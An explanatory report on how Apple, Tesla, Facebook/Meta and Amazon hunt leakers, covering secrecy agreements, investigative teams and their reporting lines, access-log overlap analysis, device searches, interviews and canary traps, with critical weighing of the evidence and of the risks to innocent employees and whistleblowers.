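# Leak hunting at Apple, Tesla, Facebook and Amazon

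## What is leak hunting, and why do technology companies do it?

A leak occurs when someone passes internal company information to an outsider without permission. Leak hunting is a company's organised effort to prevent leaks and to find and punish leakers. Apple, Tesla, Amazon and Facebook (which renamed itself Meta in October 2021) all do it. Security professionals usually class this work under "insider threat", their term for the harm that people with legitimate access can do to an organisation. The term also covers spies and thieves.

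Corporate secrecy is older than the teams that now enforce it. Apple's co-founder, Steve Jobs, traced his silence about the company's inner workings to Walt Disney, whose firm numbered its memos about a planned Florida theme park in the 1960s so that it could track them, according to Lashinsky (2012), in *This is how Apple keeps the secrets*. Apple's present arrangement owes much to an incident in 2010, when an employee left a prototype iPhone 4 in a bar and the technology site Gizmodo obtained it. David Rice, Apple's director of global security, told staff in 2017 that the company had created its New Product Security team because someone failed to tell it about the lost phone for three weeks, according to a recording of the briefing leaked to The Outline (*Leaked recording*). In May 2012 Jobs's successor, Tim Cook, promised to "double down on secrecy on products", though MacRumors' *Tim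 Cook at D10* (2012) reports that he also promised more openness about matters such as supplier responsibility. By 2017 The Outline saw other companies following Apple, citing Snapchat's preoccupation with leaks and a Facebook advertisement for a "Global Threat Investigations Manager". That is weak evidence of imitation, since a company of Facebook's size has its own reasons to hire investigators. There is clearer evidence that companies were policing leaks more heavily. Hackett (2021), in *Big Tech is leaking like a sieve*, described Google and Amazon stepping up surveillance of their staff after a run of leaks.

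### Four kinds of leak

The most familiar kind of leak reveals an unreleased product. Apple's investigators said at the 2017 briefing that in the previous year they had caught two employees, one at the online store and one at iTunes, who were supplying information to bloggers.

Staff can also sell customers' data. In June 2017, police in Zhejiang, China, announced that they had detained 22 people on suspicion of selling customers' names, phone numbers and Apple IDs. Most of those detained worked for Apple's sales arm in China or its contractors.

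Other employees take secrets to a rival. Xiaolang Zhang, a hardware engineer on Apple's self-driving car project, copied confidential files to his wife's laptop around the time he resigned to join XMotors, a Chinese electric-car company. He admitted the copying to Apple and then to the FBI, and FBI agent Eric Proudfoot set out the case against him in *Criminal Complaint* (2018). Al Jazeera's *Former Apple car engineer pleads guilty to trade secret theft* reports that Zhang later pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect.

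Other employees disclose how the company itself behaves. In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal published a series of articles based on internal Facebook documents, covering lenient moderation for prominent users and Instagram's effects on teenagers, among other things. Facebook replied that the articles mischaracterised its work. A whistleblower is someone who tells an authority, the press or the public about what they believe to be wrongdoing. The person need not be right, and companies often dispute the label. Martin Tripp, a Tesla technician who gave documents to a reporter in 2018, called himself a whistleblower, but Tesla called him a saboteur.

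Companies tend not to handle each of these separately. The best-documented case is Apple, where the same department, Rice's, tries to keep information from competitors, counterfeiters and the press. When Zhang's supervisor found him evasive about his resignation, he called in New Product Security, the team Apple had set up in response to a phone lost in a bar. A lawyer from Global Security, the larger department that includes this team, then reviewed Zhang's movements around the campus.

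The rules are as broad as the department's remit. The best source for them is a set of settlement papers from the National Labor Relations Board, or NLRB (2025), the US agency that enforces employees' right to act together over pay and working conditions. The papers include Apple's employee agreement of March 2025, whose single definition of confidential information covers prototypes, source code, customer data, profits, headcount plans and aggregated performance reviews.

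This matters because the tools for finding one kind of leaker also work on another, even when the reasons for secrecy don't apply. An investigator can use the same access log (an automatic record of who opened, searched, copied or sent which file, and when) to find a thief selling designs and an engineer writing to a regulator. Nearly everyone accepts that a company may hide next year's phone, but few would accept it hiding a covert project, meaning work that a company's leader hides from the board, most staff, regulators and the public because they would object to it. If the company calls both "confidential information", the investigator may never learn which one an inquiry is protecting.

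### The companies' case for secrecy

The companies' reasons are mostly commercial, and several of them are good. The first reason Apple gives its own staff is surprise. Bob Borchers, a marketing executive from the iPhone's early days, told Lashinsky that the head of security told new recruits on their first day that if a product stayed secret until launch, the press coverage was worth millions of dollars. Phil Schiller, who ran product marketing, compared a launch to a film's opening weekend and repeatedly drew the first-day spike for his staff. Nobody outside Apple can check the figure, but the queues that used to form outside its shops suggest the claim had some truth to it.

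News of the next product can also depress sales of the current one. In May 2017, just after Apple reported quarterly iPhone sales of 50.8 million, down 1 per cent on the year before, Cook told investors that earlier and more frequent reports about future iPhones had caused a "pause in purchases". Tim Long, an analyst at BMO, agreed (Reisinger, 2017, *Apple Has an ‘iPhone 8’ Problem*).

Cook was less sure than the usual retelling implies. He was answering a question about a survey that had put shoppers' intentions to buy an iPhone at a nine-year low. Fierce Network's *Apple’s Cook acknowledges ‘pause in purchases on the iPhone’* quotes him as saying that the reports "could be what's behind the data. I don't know." The effect would be hard for anyone to determine, because Apple normally launches phones in September, so some buyers would have waited that spring even without leaks. Long also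 expected demand for the new handsets to hold up when they arrived, in which case most of the affected sales were delayed rather than lost. Apple had made a similar complaint in 2011 about the iPhone 4. The claim is plausible, but it relies on Apple's own account of a disappointing quarter.

The trade in stolen parts is easier to document. Rice told the 2017 briefing that the casing is the most valuable part to a thief, because anyone who has it more or less knows what Apple is about to ship. Buyers advertised at bus stops and in factory dormitories in China, and in some cases workers received as much as a year's wages for smuggling parts out. In 2013 Apple bought back about 19,000 casings before it announced the iPhone 5C, and another 11,000 before the phones reached customers. These are Apple's own numbers, which Rice gave to staff in private, so he was not trying to impress the public,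 though he may well have wanted to impress the staff.

Companies also worry about leaks to rivals. A competitor that learns of a product early has more time to respond, and one that obtains the design can skip much of the development work. The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2023) accuses Weibao Wang, a software engineer on Apple's car project, of taking the project's entire source code. It also alleges that he had accepted a job with a competitor more than four months before he resigned from Apple. Wang boarded a flight to China late on the day agents searched his home.

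Companies also keep secrets to protect customers' privacy, which has little to do with product launches. Customers and suppliers give Apple confidential information, and Apple reminds employees in its staff policy, *Business Conduct* (2020), that compromising that trust can bring legal liability. Those customers and suppliers have an interest in this secrecy too, because the information is theirs.

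Companies also hunt leaks so that executives can speak candidly to staff. Executives who expect their words to appear in the press will say less at company meetings, and staff will learn less from them. A former employee recalled Jobs warning staff that anyone who disclosed what he said in a company-wide broadcast would face dismissal and prosecution. The same employee recalled having nightmares about it, which suggests that such threats make staff less candid themselves.

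The need for candour is the only one of these arguments that gives a company much reason to stop staff disclosing its conduct, and it is the hardest to measure. The others concern designs, sales and personal data, so a company that uses them against an employee who reported wrongdoing needs to show that the disclosure also revealed that kind of information.

### What employees agree to

Apple's corporate employees sign a non-disclosure agreement, a contract in which a person promises to keep stated information confidential, before they start work. Under the 2025 text, they may not share confidential information even with colleagues, unless those colleagues need it for their work. The duty continues after they leave Apple and ends only when the information becomes generally available to the public without a breach of confidence. If someone leaks a fact to the press, every other employee must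 still treat it as secret. Apple may respond to a breach by dismissing the employee, suing, seeking a court order or helping prosecutors.

The NLRB settlement required Apple to spell out some of the agreement's exceptions. Apple admitted no violation of the law, but it agreed to stop using a rule that defined confidential information as anything it had not "explicitly, publicly, or purposefully disclosed", which was broad enough to include an employee's own salary. Employees may now discuss pay, hours and working conditions, disclose information about unlawful acts in the workplace, and complain to a government agency without telling Apple. They must do so without "unnecessary disclosure" of confidential information to third parties, which leaves them to guess what a lawyer would consider necessary. On trade secrets, the agreement restates federal law, which protects a person who reveals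 one in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime or other violation. That protection does not cover giving the secret to a journalist.

Apple's conduct policy, which employees review and certify each year, covers monitoring. Apple reserves the right, subject to local law and its own review process, to search and archive any data or messages, including those from personal accounts, when staff use its network or use any device for its business, whoever owns the device. It may also search bags and locked desks on company premises. Staff must cooperate with investigations and can lose their jobs for failing to report a colleague's breach. The 2025 version adds a promise not to use these powers to monitor union activity.

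Rice said at the 2017 briefing that Apple has no "Big Brother culture" and that nobody on his team reads staff emails. He may have been right about the daily routine, but an employee deciding whether to write to a reporter has to consider what Apple is entitled to do once an investigation begins.

### Compartmenting at Apple

Apple also limits what any one employee could leak through compartmenting, which restricts knowledge of a project to named people who may not discuss it with colleagues outside the group. At Apple, those people are "disclosed" on the project. Lashinsky says other staff learn that something new is under way when carpenters arrive, walls go up, clear windows turn frosted, and badges stop opening certain doors. Some recruits accept a job without knowing what they will work on. In STVP's *Keeping Company Secrets* (2024), the transcript of a talk at Stanford, Lashinsky calls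 the start of a meeting an "awkward kabuki dance", because each person must find out whether the others are disclosed without naming the subject.

The car project's procedure is known in detail because the FBI had to describe it to charge Zhang. According to Proudfoot's affidavit, someone already disclosed had to sponsor each newcomer and submit a request, with a business justification, through an internal software tool. An administrator then approved or refused it. Disclosed staff attended secrecy training in person, where Apple told them to keep the project secret even from their families. Most had to apply separately for access to the project's databases.

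In 2018, about 5,000 of Apple's more than 135,000 full-time employees had been told about the project, and about 2,700 could open at least one of its databases. *Cracking the Code of Apple's Notorious Secrecy Efforts* (Pressman and Lashinsky, 2019) reports that a later complaint against another employee, Jizhong Chen, put the number of "core" staff with full access at 1,200. The project was not listed at the building that housed it.

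Five thousand people were in on the project, and Apple had spoken publicly in general terms about its interest in self-driving technology, so the compartments protected the project's details more than its existence. Lashinsky adds that they kept employees focused on their own work and made office politics difficult, because the average employee did not know enough to take part. The drawback is that only the most senior people see how the pieces fit together. The compartments also help leak hunters. Apple's software records every disclosure, so when a detail of a project gets out, they can start with a list of the people who were supposed to know.

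## Who looks for leakers at the four companies, and whom do they answer to?

Apple's investigators, who start from that list, work for Global Security, and the company does not disclose how many there are. Most public knowledge of the department comes from the 2017 staff briefing that The Outline obtained. That briefing was Apple's own account, intended for the roughly 100 employees in the room. It is also nine years old, and Apple has since replaced several people at the top. There is even less evidence about the other three companies, and it comes from former employees, job advertisements and press reports.

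### Apple

In 2017 Apple had separate units for preventing and detecting leaks. New Product Security worked mainly on prevention and focused mostly on the supply chain. Rice told the audience that it was "really a secrecy group". Secrecy Program Management placed its own people in some product teams to help staff keep secrets. When information got out, Worldwide Investigations tried to find out what had happened and who was responsible. The division was loose in practice. For example, Xiaolang Zhang's supervisor took his suspicions to New Product Security.

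Both directors had worked for the US government. Rice had been a Navy cryptologist and then spent four years analysing network weaknesses at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency. Lee Freedman, who ran Worldwide Investigations, had been a federal prosecutor in Brooklyn and a chief of computer hacking crimes before joining Apple in 2011. Some of the investigators had worked for the NSA, the FBI, the Secret Service or the armed forces.

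People with these careers know how to follow a trail of records, but at Apple they need less permission to do it. A prosecutor generally has to persuade a judge before reading a suspect's messages, while Apple's staff policy already gives the company the right to read messages on its own network.

Rice described the department's job to staff more narrowly than Apple's written rules suggest. He told them the strict limits applied to unreleased products and services and when they would be available. He said employees could complain about a boss, reveal their salary, or talk to law enforcement "if the company is doing something illegal". The Outline does not report him saying they could talk to journalists. Employees also could not have relied on a remark at a briefing if the written rules were stricter.

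Apple's Global Security answers to the general counsel, the company's chief lawyer, who answers to the chief executive. Apple's online profile *Jennifer Newstead* lists global security among the current general counsel's duties, and Apple's *Katherine Adams* gives her predecessor's title as senior vice president of "Legal and Global Security". The arrangement may predate both women's tenures. When Bruce Sewell retired as general counsel, he thanked his "colleagues in legal and global security" in a statement Apple (2017) published.

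Putting a lawyer in charge of leak investigations gives some protection against abuse. A general counsel represents the company, not its chief executive, so she has a professional reason to refuse an improper investigation. But she also reports to the chief executive, who is best placed to ask for one.

Both posts changed hands in 2026. Newstead, who had been Meta's chief legal officer for six years, became general counsel on 1 March under a plan that Apple (2025) had announced in December. In September John Ternus succeeded Tim Cook as chief executive and Cook became executive chairman, according to the Associated Press. Cook had taken a personal interest in leaks. In a video shown at the 2017 briefing, the marketing executive Greg Joswiak told staff that leaks had "become a big deal for Tim". It is not yet clear whether they matter as much to Ternus.

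Apple's information security staff have a different boss. They belonged to Corporate Services, which Luca Maestri, a former chief financial officer, led and which reported to Cook through him, according to Apple's *Luca Maestri*. MacRumors' *Ex-Apple CFO Luca Maestri Winding Down His Time at the Company* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Maestri gave up leading Corporate Services in 2026 and that Kevan Parekh, the current chief financial officer, is taking over. If these staff hold the access logs, as they would in most large companies, a leak investigator needs help from people outside the general counsel's department, and the two chains of command meet only at the chief executive.

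It is less clear who runs Global Security from day to day. According to a LinkedIn profile cited in King (2020), Thomas Moyer, who had been at Apple for about 15 years, became head of Global Security in November 2018. It is uncertain how his post related to Rice's. Moyer came to public attention through a case unrelated to leaks. Prosecutors accused him of offering iPads to a sheriff's office in return for gun permits for Apple's executive protection team, and a jury found him not guilty, according to AppleInsider's *Apple security chief found not guilty of bribery charges over firearm permits*.

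### Screening at Apple's factories

Much of Global Security's work in 2017 concerned factory workers in China, most of them employed by Apple's suppliers. Guards checked them every time they entered or left. Rice said the Transportation Security Administration, which screens passengers at US airports, handled at most 1.8 million people a day, while Apple's figure for just 40 Chinese factories was 2.7 million, rising to 3 million when production increased. He also gave a yearly total of about 221 million "transits", close to the 223 million visits he attributed to the world's 25 biggest theme parks.

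Rice's daily and yearly figures seem inconsistent. At 2.7 million checks a day, the factories would pass the yearly figure of 221 million in 82 days and reach nearly 1 billion in a year. A single transit may have involved four or five checks, or the yearly total may have covered fewer sites. The Outline reports no explanation from Rice.

The discrepancy affects his comparison, because 221 million transits a year average about 600,000 a day, a third of the TSA's peak. The Outline's description of Apple's screening as "bigger than the TSA" therefore depends on the daily figure. The operation was very large either way, though neither figure shows how many of the guards worked for Apple and how many for its suppliers.

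Rice said that thefts from factories had fallen so far that in 2016, for the first time, more leaks came from Apple's own campuses than from the supply chain. Gate checks can find a stolen casing but not information that someone has memorised, so this shift left more of the leaks for Freedman's team to investigate.

### Tesla

Tesla recruited its best-known investigators from the ride-hailing company Uber. In early 2018 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, made Jeff Jones, a senior security executive at Uber, his head of global security. He also hired two Uber investigators, Nicholas Gicinto and Jacob Nocon, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *When Elon Musk Tried to Destroy a Tesla Whistleblower*. Both investigators sued a former Uber colleague for defamation over his claims of covert surveillance at the company, some of which he later withdrew. Musk told Gizmodo that Uber had blamed Gicinto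 "for the sins of others".

Sean Gouthro, who managed security at the Gigafactory, Tesla's battery plant in Nevada, says that Musk interviewed all three men himself. A chief executive might well interview his next head of security, but interviewing the investigators too is much less usual. Gouthro is the only source for this, and he had fallen out with the company. Tesla dismissed him in December 2018 for what it called "poor performance", though he says his reviews were mostly positive. He then filed a whistleblower report with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Tesla called his allegations "untrue and sensationalized" but did not address the details.

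Gouthro is not the only source for Musk's closeness to the investigators. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that Musk sent a team to find the leaker after Business Insider published figures on wasted material at the Gigafactory in June 2018. Gouthro says the investigators briefed Musk by video conference after questioning Martin Tripp, the technician responsible. The evidence for another allegation is much weaker because it is second-hand. Gouthro says a company lawyer told him that Andrew Ceroni, Gouthro's predecessor at the plant, had spied on a union meeting on Musk's orders. Ceroni declined to comment.

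Gouthro had served in the Marines and then worked at Facebook, in a centre that responded to dangerous events on live video. One of his subordinates, Karl Hansen, had been an investigator in the US Army. Gouthro says that Tesla also kept outside private investigators on retainer. If so, counting only its employees would understate its ability to investigate.

Gouthro said the plant's ordinary security was much weaker. By his account, the badge scanners were so unreliable that guards let in anyone with a convincing piece of paper, and scrap dealers called him to report people trying to sell them car parts. If he is right, Tesla had skilled leak investigators but could not reliably tell who was in the building.

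Jones left in November 2018, less than a year after Musk appointed him. Little is public about who has led the team since.

### Facebook and Meta

Facebook's investigations unit is harder to describe, because much of the public account comes from one person. NDTV, summarising a Guardian article, names the head of investigations as Sonya Ahuja and calls her group a "rat-catching" team. The source is an unnamed former employee whom the team had questioned. He could describe his own interview, but he would not necessarily have known how large the team was or who gave it instructions.

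Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, took a visible part in at least one hunt. At a weekly staff meeting in 2015 he warned, "We're going to find the leaker, and we're going to fire them", and a week later he told staff that the company had done so. His statements show that he knew of the inquiry, but not that Ahuja reported to him.

By 2025 Meta was recruiting for a newer group, Insider Trust. Gazetteer SF's *Meta is assembling a new team to hunt down leakers* describes an advertisement for a security detection engineer. The engineer would improve Meta's tools for spotting "malicious activities" and "carry out complex internal investigations" with the human resources and legal teams. The people leading Apple's leak investigations in 2017 had backgrounds in intelligence and prosecution, whereas Meta wanted an investigator who could also build detection software. Meta did not respond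 to Gazetteer SF's request for comment.

It is unclear whether Insider Trust replaced Ahuja's unit or joined it. A Meta spokesperson told Quartz that an investigation led the company to dismiss roughly 20 employees in early 2025, but it is unclear which of the two units was responsible for it. Newstead was still Meta's chief legal officer at the time, so Insider Trust was to work with her lawyers. This does not show that she directed leak inquiries at Meta, but she came to Apple from a company that was actively pursuing leakers.

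### Amazon

The fullest public description of Amazon's arrangements comes from two job listings, which the company later disowned, for analysts in the Global Intelligence Program, part of Global Security Operations in Phoenix, Arizona. Hackett (2020), in *After public outcry, Amazon deletes listings for 2 intelligence jobs*, describes a group that reported to Amazon's leadership on risks ranging from protests and geopolitical crises to insider threats and the theft of trade secrets. Amazon also wanted the analysts to follow "labor organizing threats against the company", and listed organised labour alongside hate groups and terrorism.

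Amazon removed both listings on 1 September 2020, after they caused an outcry. Its spokesperson told Vice that the post "was not an accurate description of the role" and that Amazon had published it in error. This is hard to accept without more detail, because one listing had been on Amazon's own jobs site since January and the other since July, and the spokesperson did not answer Vice's questions about how the mistake had happened. Still, the listings are evidence only of what a recruiter had in mind, and the analysts' actual work may have been different.

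If the listings were even roughly right, the same office watched for people stealing designs and for people forming a union, which US law protects. An analyst who treats both groups as threats has little reason to keep information about them separate. The listings describe analysts who gather and report information, but do not establish who at Amazon questions a suspected leaker.

Several of Amazon's former security staff doubted that the company could see what its employees were taking. In November 2021 the US investigative newsroom Reveal and the magazine WIRED published an investigation based on internal documents and interviews. Gary Gagnon, whom Amazon had hired in early 2017 as vice president of information security, told WIRED that the consumer business's security had been "put together with tape and bubblegum". He said Amazon routinely refused his requests for money to hire more people,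 according to Business Insider (2021).

The most serious finding for leak hunting comes from NordVPN's *Scathing report details data security negligence at Amazon* (2021), which says that security teams could not tell who had copied data inside the company or how much they had taken. The article is a summary, and NordVPN sells privacy software, so it benefits from alarm about data security. In Reveal's *Amazon Leaks*, a former executive makes the narrower claim that Amazon could not track where all of its data was. Former customer service workers told WIRED that colleagues had looked up the purchases of celebrities and former partners. Business Insider reports that Amazon denied this was widespread.

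Other former security employees had made similar complaints in February 2021. One told Politico, in *‘Millions of people’s data is at risk’*, that Amazon had found "hundreds of thousands of accounts" that still worked after their owners had left. All of Politico's insiders criticised Amazon's control over access to data and its ability to detect hacks. According to IAPP's *Tech company's ex-employees make claims of insufficient data security practices* (2021), Amazon called the claims "inaccurate, unsubstantiated and dated" and said that its policies and technology were comprehensive.

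The complaints are strong evidence that Amazon struggled to trace the misuse of customer data. Gagnon held a senior post, and the insiders who spoke to Politico had described much the same weakness nine months earlier. Still, former employees can have grievances, and some of those who complained were describing systems that Amazon may since have repaired. The complaints are weaker evidence about leaks of Amazon's own plans. Gagnon also said that security around unannounced products was strong, so Amazon seems to have guarded its own secrets better than its customers' data.

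Amazon (2025) has since told investors that several chief information security officers, each with a trained team, report to a single chief security officer. It is not known whether the Global Intelligence Program also answers to that officer.

### Oversight from outside management

Directors at Apple and Amazon help oversee security. The Audit Committee of Apple's board regularly discusses cybersecurity risks with the general counsel and the heads of information security, business conduct and internal audit, according to Apple (2024). Amazon's Audit Committee and board review the company's assessments of cybersecurity risks, and a separate Security Committee of independent directors receives reports from the chief security officer.

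These arrangements cover hacking and the loss of data. The directors would probably hear about a large theft by an employee as an incident, but they might never hear about an inquiry into who spoke to a reporter, since neither company lists leak inquiries among the matters its directors review. Even at Apple, the directors would hear about security partly from the general counsel, who is also in charge of the leak hunters.

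Evidence about who has the authority to open an inquiry is similarly limited, and most of it comes from single cases. The table uses descriptions of the teams that the companies, their former staff and the press gave at different dates between 2015 and 2026.

| Company | Size of team | Background of staff | Who can open an inquiry | Review from outside management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Unknown | NSA, FBI, Secret Service, military, federal prosecution | Formal rule unknown; a supervisor called in New Product Security over Zhang | Audit Committee reviews cybersecurity; any review of leak inquiries unknown |
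| Tesla | Unknown; outside private investigators as well, according to Gouthro | Uber's security department, US military | Musk, in 2018; others unknown | Unknown |
| Facebook and Meta | Unknown | Unknown for Ahuja's unit; Insider Trust sought a security engineer | Unknown; Zuckerberg publicly announced one hunt in 2015 | Unknown |
| Amazon | Unknown; two analyst posts advertised in 2020 | Unknown | Unknown | Audit and Security Committees review cybersecurity; any review of leak inquiries unknown |

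## How do investigators find the source of a leak?

Leak investigators usually start with a copy of what got out and a long list of people who could have sent it. They shorten the list with access logs, search the devices and messages of whoever is left, and then question the most likely suspect. If that fails, they can set a trap and wait for the leaker to act again. None of the four companies publishes its procedure, so this order is pieced together from separate cases, and a real inquiry may skip the early steps. Apple's inquiry into Xiaolang Zhang, for example, began because his supervisor found him evasive.

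### Access logs

Investigators naturally start with access logs, because the logs already exist and the suspect can't tell that anyone is reading them. They list every account that opened the leaked document before the press had it. That could be hundreds of accounts for a widely read document, but if several documents have reached the same reporter, investigators can look for accounts that appear on every list.

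An invented example shows why this is powerful and also why it can go wrong. Suppose a company has 20,000 staff and three of its files leak. The logs show that 400 people opened the first file, 250 the second and 90 the third. If opening one file had nothing to do with opening another, the number of people expected to have opened all three by chance would be:

20,000 × (400 ÷ 20,000) × (250 ÷ 20,000) × (90 ÷ 20,000) = 0.0225

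On average, the search would match about 0.02 innocent people, or one for every 44 companies like this one. If it returns one name, the case looks almost solved.

But people open files because of their jobs. Suppose all three files concern one product, 50 people work on it, and each of them has an 80 per cent chance of having opened any one of the files. About 40 of them would then have opened each file, well within the totals above. The number expected to have opened all three is 50 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 26, which is more than a thousand times the first estimate. All 26 may have had a good reason to read the files. If one of them is the leaker and the investigator knows nothing else, each has roughly a 4 per cent chance of being that person. The true overlap would probably be larger, because someone who reads one project document tends to read the others.

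A search that returns one name can be more dangerous than one that returns 26. Suppose the only person who opened all three files is a project coordinator whose job is to open everything. The real leaker may have opened two of them and seen the third on a colleague's screen, or two people may have leaked separately. In either case the coordinator is the only match, and the figure of 0.02 makes that match look damning. But 0.02 is the number of innocent matches to expect if access to each file were independent, not the probability that the coordinator is innocent.

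How much another leak helps depends on who reads the leaked file. A fourth file that the same team reads would leave most of the 26 on the list, whereas a file from an unrelated department could remove nearly all of them. Timing and behaviour also help, since someone who exported a file the evening before an article appeared is a better suspect than someone who read it three months earlier. A log identifies an account, so the investigator still has to show who was using it.

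The best public description of such records in a leak inquiry comes from a former Facebook employee questioned by Sonya Ahuja, the company's head of investigations. According to Neowin's summary of the Guardian's 2018 report, the investigators showed him records of screenshots he had taken and of links he had clicked or merely hovered over, which is far more detail than a list of opened files. The account is specific, but it comes from one unnamed man. Facebook's spokeswoman, Bertie Thomson, defended the general practice, saying "companies routinely use business records".

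Investigators can also use records from outside the document system, such as video footage of employees copying documents (The Intercept, 2022). All these methods depend on the company keeping good records, which former Amazon security staff said Amazon did not do for customer data.

### Devices and messages

A log can show that someone had a document, but not that they gave it to a reporter. Investigators also need evidence that the two were in contact, and the easiest places to look are the laptops, phones, email accounts and networks that the company provides.

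Employment contracts can permit much broader searches. A European content moderator for Facebook showed the Guardian a contract that let the company monitor his emails, phone calls, internet use and social media activity, including his personal Facebook account. Privacy International's *Silicon Valley's ruthless code of secrecy* reports that it also allowed random searches of his bags, and of his car while it was on company premises. The contract is good evidence of what the company could do, but not of how often it did so.

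Al Gidari, a privacy specialist at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, called such tools "common, widespread, intrusive and legal". According to Stanford CIS's *'They'll squash you like a bug'*, he argued that companies already have to take steps to detect crime, so it is unsurprising that they use the same tools to enforce contracts. His argument explains why a company rarely needs to build new tools to hunt leakers. This is one expert's view, and the law on monitoring staff differs between countries.

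Benjamin Fearnow is the best-known example of someone whom investigators confronted with his private messages. In 2016 he was a contractor on Facebook's Trending Topics team, which chose news stories to highlight on the site. He sent several internal memos to Michael Nuñez, a reporter at Gizmodo. In one, Mark Zuckerberg rebuked staff after someone crossed out "Black Lives Matter" on a company wall and wrote "All Lives Matter". WIRED reported in 2018 that Ahuja then told Fearnow she had his messages with Nuñez on Gchat, Google's chat service. Facebook dismissed him. TheWrap's *Mark Zuckerberg Is ‘Worried’ About Fake News*, which summarises the WIRED article, also says his bosses told him they had a copy of the messages.

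It is unclear how Facebook obtained messages from a Google service. Fearnow might have used a work computer or Facebook's network, but that is a guess. Facebook was almost certainly right that he was the source of the memos.

Facebook also dismissed a second contractor on the same team, who may not have leaked anything. According to TheWrap's summary, he had "liked" the Black Lives Matter story and was friends with Nuñez on Facebook. Axios' *Murdoch threats pushed Zuckerberg to reexamine news business* (2018) adds that he had once lived with Fearnow and Nuñez, and that he said he had leaked nothing.

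If he was telling the truth, he lost his job because of who he knew. His case raises the same problem as the logs. A leaker's friend will often know the same reporters, read the same memos and like the same articles without being a leaker himself. Facebook may have had other evidence against him, but the public evidence does not justify much confidence that he leaked.

David Rice says nobody on his team at Apple reads staff emails. Of the two employees Apple caught in 2016, one had started talking to a journalist over Twitter and the other already had a friend who was a reporter, according to The Outline.

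Apple evidently learned about both relationships, but it could have done so without reading anyone's email. The employees might have confessed, a colleague might have reported them, or the Twitter exchange might have begun in public. Investigators might also have found messages on a work device. Rice's assurance about email could therefore be true even if Apple read other kinds of messages.

Lee Freedman, who ran Apple's leak investigations, told staff that some people had leaked after a bad performance review, but that leakers were often enthusiasts who wanted to share something they were proud of. Asked what leakers had in common, he said "they look just like you guys". If he is right, managers who watch for disgruntled staff will miss many leakers and suspect many people who are merely unhappy, which is one reason investigators rely on records more than on suspicion.

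### Interviews

Investigators usually have evidence to show a suspect before they question them. The former Facebook employee arrived for a meeting and found Ahuja there with records of his screenshots and clicks. Showing a suspect such records makes a false denial harder to sustain. It may also lead to an admission, which can settle whether a match in the logs was a coincidence. Zhang, for example, admitted to Apple that he had copied files.

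Suspects often cannot tell how much the investigators know. The former Facebook employee said the investigators "strongly indicated" that they had his chats with a journalist, including some from before he joined the company. Facebook's having those earlier chats would be surprising, since he was not yet using its equipment. They might have come from a device or account he later used at work. Or the investigators might have been bluffing, because a suspect who believes they have everything is more likely to confess.

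Apple encourages people to confess before it finds them. Rice told staff that nine times out of ten, people got into trouble because they had tried to cover up a mistake, as with the lost iPhone prototype. Rice probably didn't mean the figure literally, and benefits when staff report themselves. Confessing would still be sensible for someone who had left a prototype in a bar, but Rice's remark is much less reassuring for someone who had deliberately given documents to a reporter.

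An innocent person has a harder time in these interviews. The employer holds the records and decides what they mean, and most US employers can dismiss someone without proving misconduct. The second Facebook contractor denied leaking but lost his job.

### Canary traps

When logs and interviews do not identify the leaker, investigators can set a canary trap for the next leak. They give each recipient a slightly different version of a text, so that they can trace a leaked copy to the person who received it.

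The sender picks k places in the text where either of two forms would look natural, such as "I am" and "I'm". Each combination of choices makes a different version, so k places give 2^k versions. To send a different version to each of 10,000 recipients, the sender needs 14 places, which give 16,384 versions. Each extra place doubles the number, so a company with 150,000 staff needs only 18.

The minimum number of marks leaves no room for error, however. Suppose 10,000 people receive an email with 14 marks and a newspaper quotes a passage containing five of them. Five marks distinguish only 32 groups, so about 312 people could have received that wording. A copying error is worse, because it can implicate the wrong person. If an editor changes "I'm" to "I am", the text no longer matches the leaker's version. But 10,000 of the 16,384 possible versions were sent to someone, so there is roughly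 a 61 per cent chance that the altered text matches another employee's. A careful sender would add at least one more mark than the minimum. If that mark is set so that every version has an even number of "I'm"-type choices, any single change produces a version that nobody received.

Someone also has to create all these versions, deliver them and record who got which. The Intercept describes a hypothetical system that could do this automatically and make each marked email look as though it had gone to a whole group.

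Elon Musk says that Tesla used a simple version of the method. In 2008 the blog Valleywag published a letter from a "Tesla insider", which revealed that the company had only about $9 million in cash. Four days later an employee apologised for writing it. In October 2022 a Twitter user asked Musk how Tesla had caught the leaker. He replied that the company had sent apparently identical emails with "either one or two spaces between sentences, forming a binary signature", according to NDTV. Tesla had fewer than 400 employees at the time, and The Intercept points out that nine sentences would have been enough to give each of them a different version.

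It is less certain that Tesla caught the letter's writer this way. According to Ashlee Vance's 2015 biography, Musk retyped the letter, printed it and searched the printer logs for a document of a similar size. The Sunday Times and Gawker reported that investigators took fingerprints from a printout found near a copier, though neither explained how Tesla could have matched them to an employee.

Vance's version fits the known facts better. The employee wrote the letter, so it would not have contained any marks that Tesla put in its own emails. A marked email could have exposed the employee only if he or she had leaked that email too, and Tesla would have had to send it before the letter appeared or within the next four days. Musk may have been remembering a different leak, or combining two. His account is first-hand, but he gave it 14 years later, and a story about a clever trap can discourage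 leakers even if it is inaccurate.

Tesla's other reported attempt failed. Gawker wrote in 2009 that Musk had sent each employee a slightly different version of an email he expected someone to leak, with variations such as "I am" and "I'm". The company's general counsel then apparently forwarded his own copy to everyone, so staff could compare two versions, and anyone who wanted to leak the email could use the lawyer's. Gawker is the only source for this, but the mistake is plausible. A trap like this works only if recipients don't know about it, and every senior person who isn't told makes it more likely that someone will spoil it by accident.

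Canary traps also have more general weaknesses. Retyping a document removes marks in the spacing but not marks in the wording. Two people can spot the wording marks by comparing their copies, and a reporter who describes the document without quoting it reproduces neither kind. To catch a leaker even then, the company has to vary the facts, for example by telling one suspect about a product feature that does not exist and waiting to see whether the press reports it. This is more robust, but it means deceiving staff, and people may act on the false information.

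Marks survived in copied text in one well-documented case, though it did not involve a leak. Genius, a song lyrics website, suspected Google of copying its lyrics, so it varied the straight and curly apostrophes in them to spell "red-handed" in Morse code. The Intercept reports that the same pattern appeared in Google's search results. The pattern survived because the text reached Google without anyone retyping it or standardizing the punctuation.

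### Hewlett-Packard's false tip

In a sting, investigators use bait, a false identity or an informant to make the leaker reveal themselves. The best-documented sting in the technology industry was at the computer maker Hewlett-Packard (HP). The evidence is much better than for anything at Apple, Tesla, Facebook or Amazon, because Congress obtained HP's internal emails and questioned its executives under oath.

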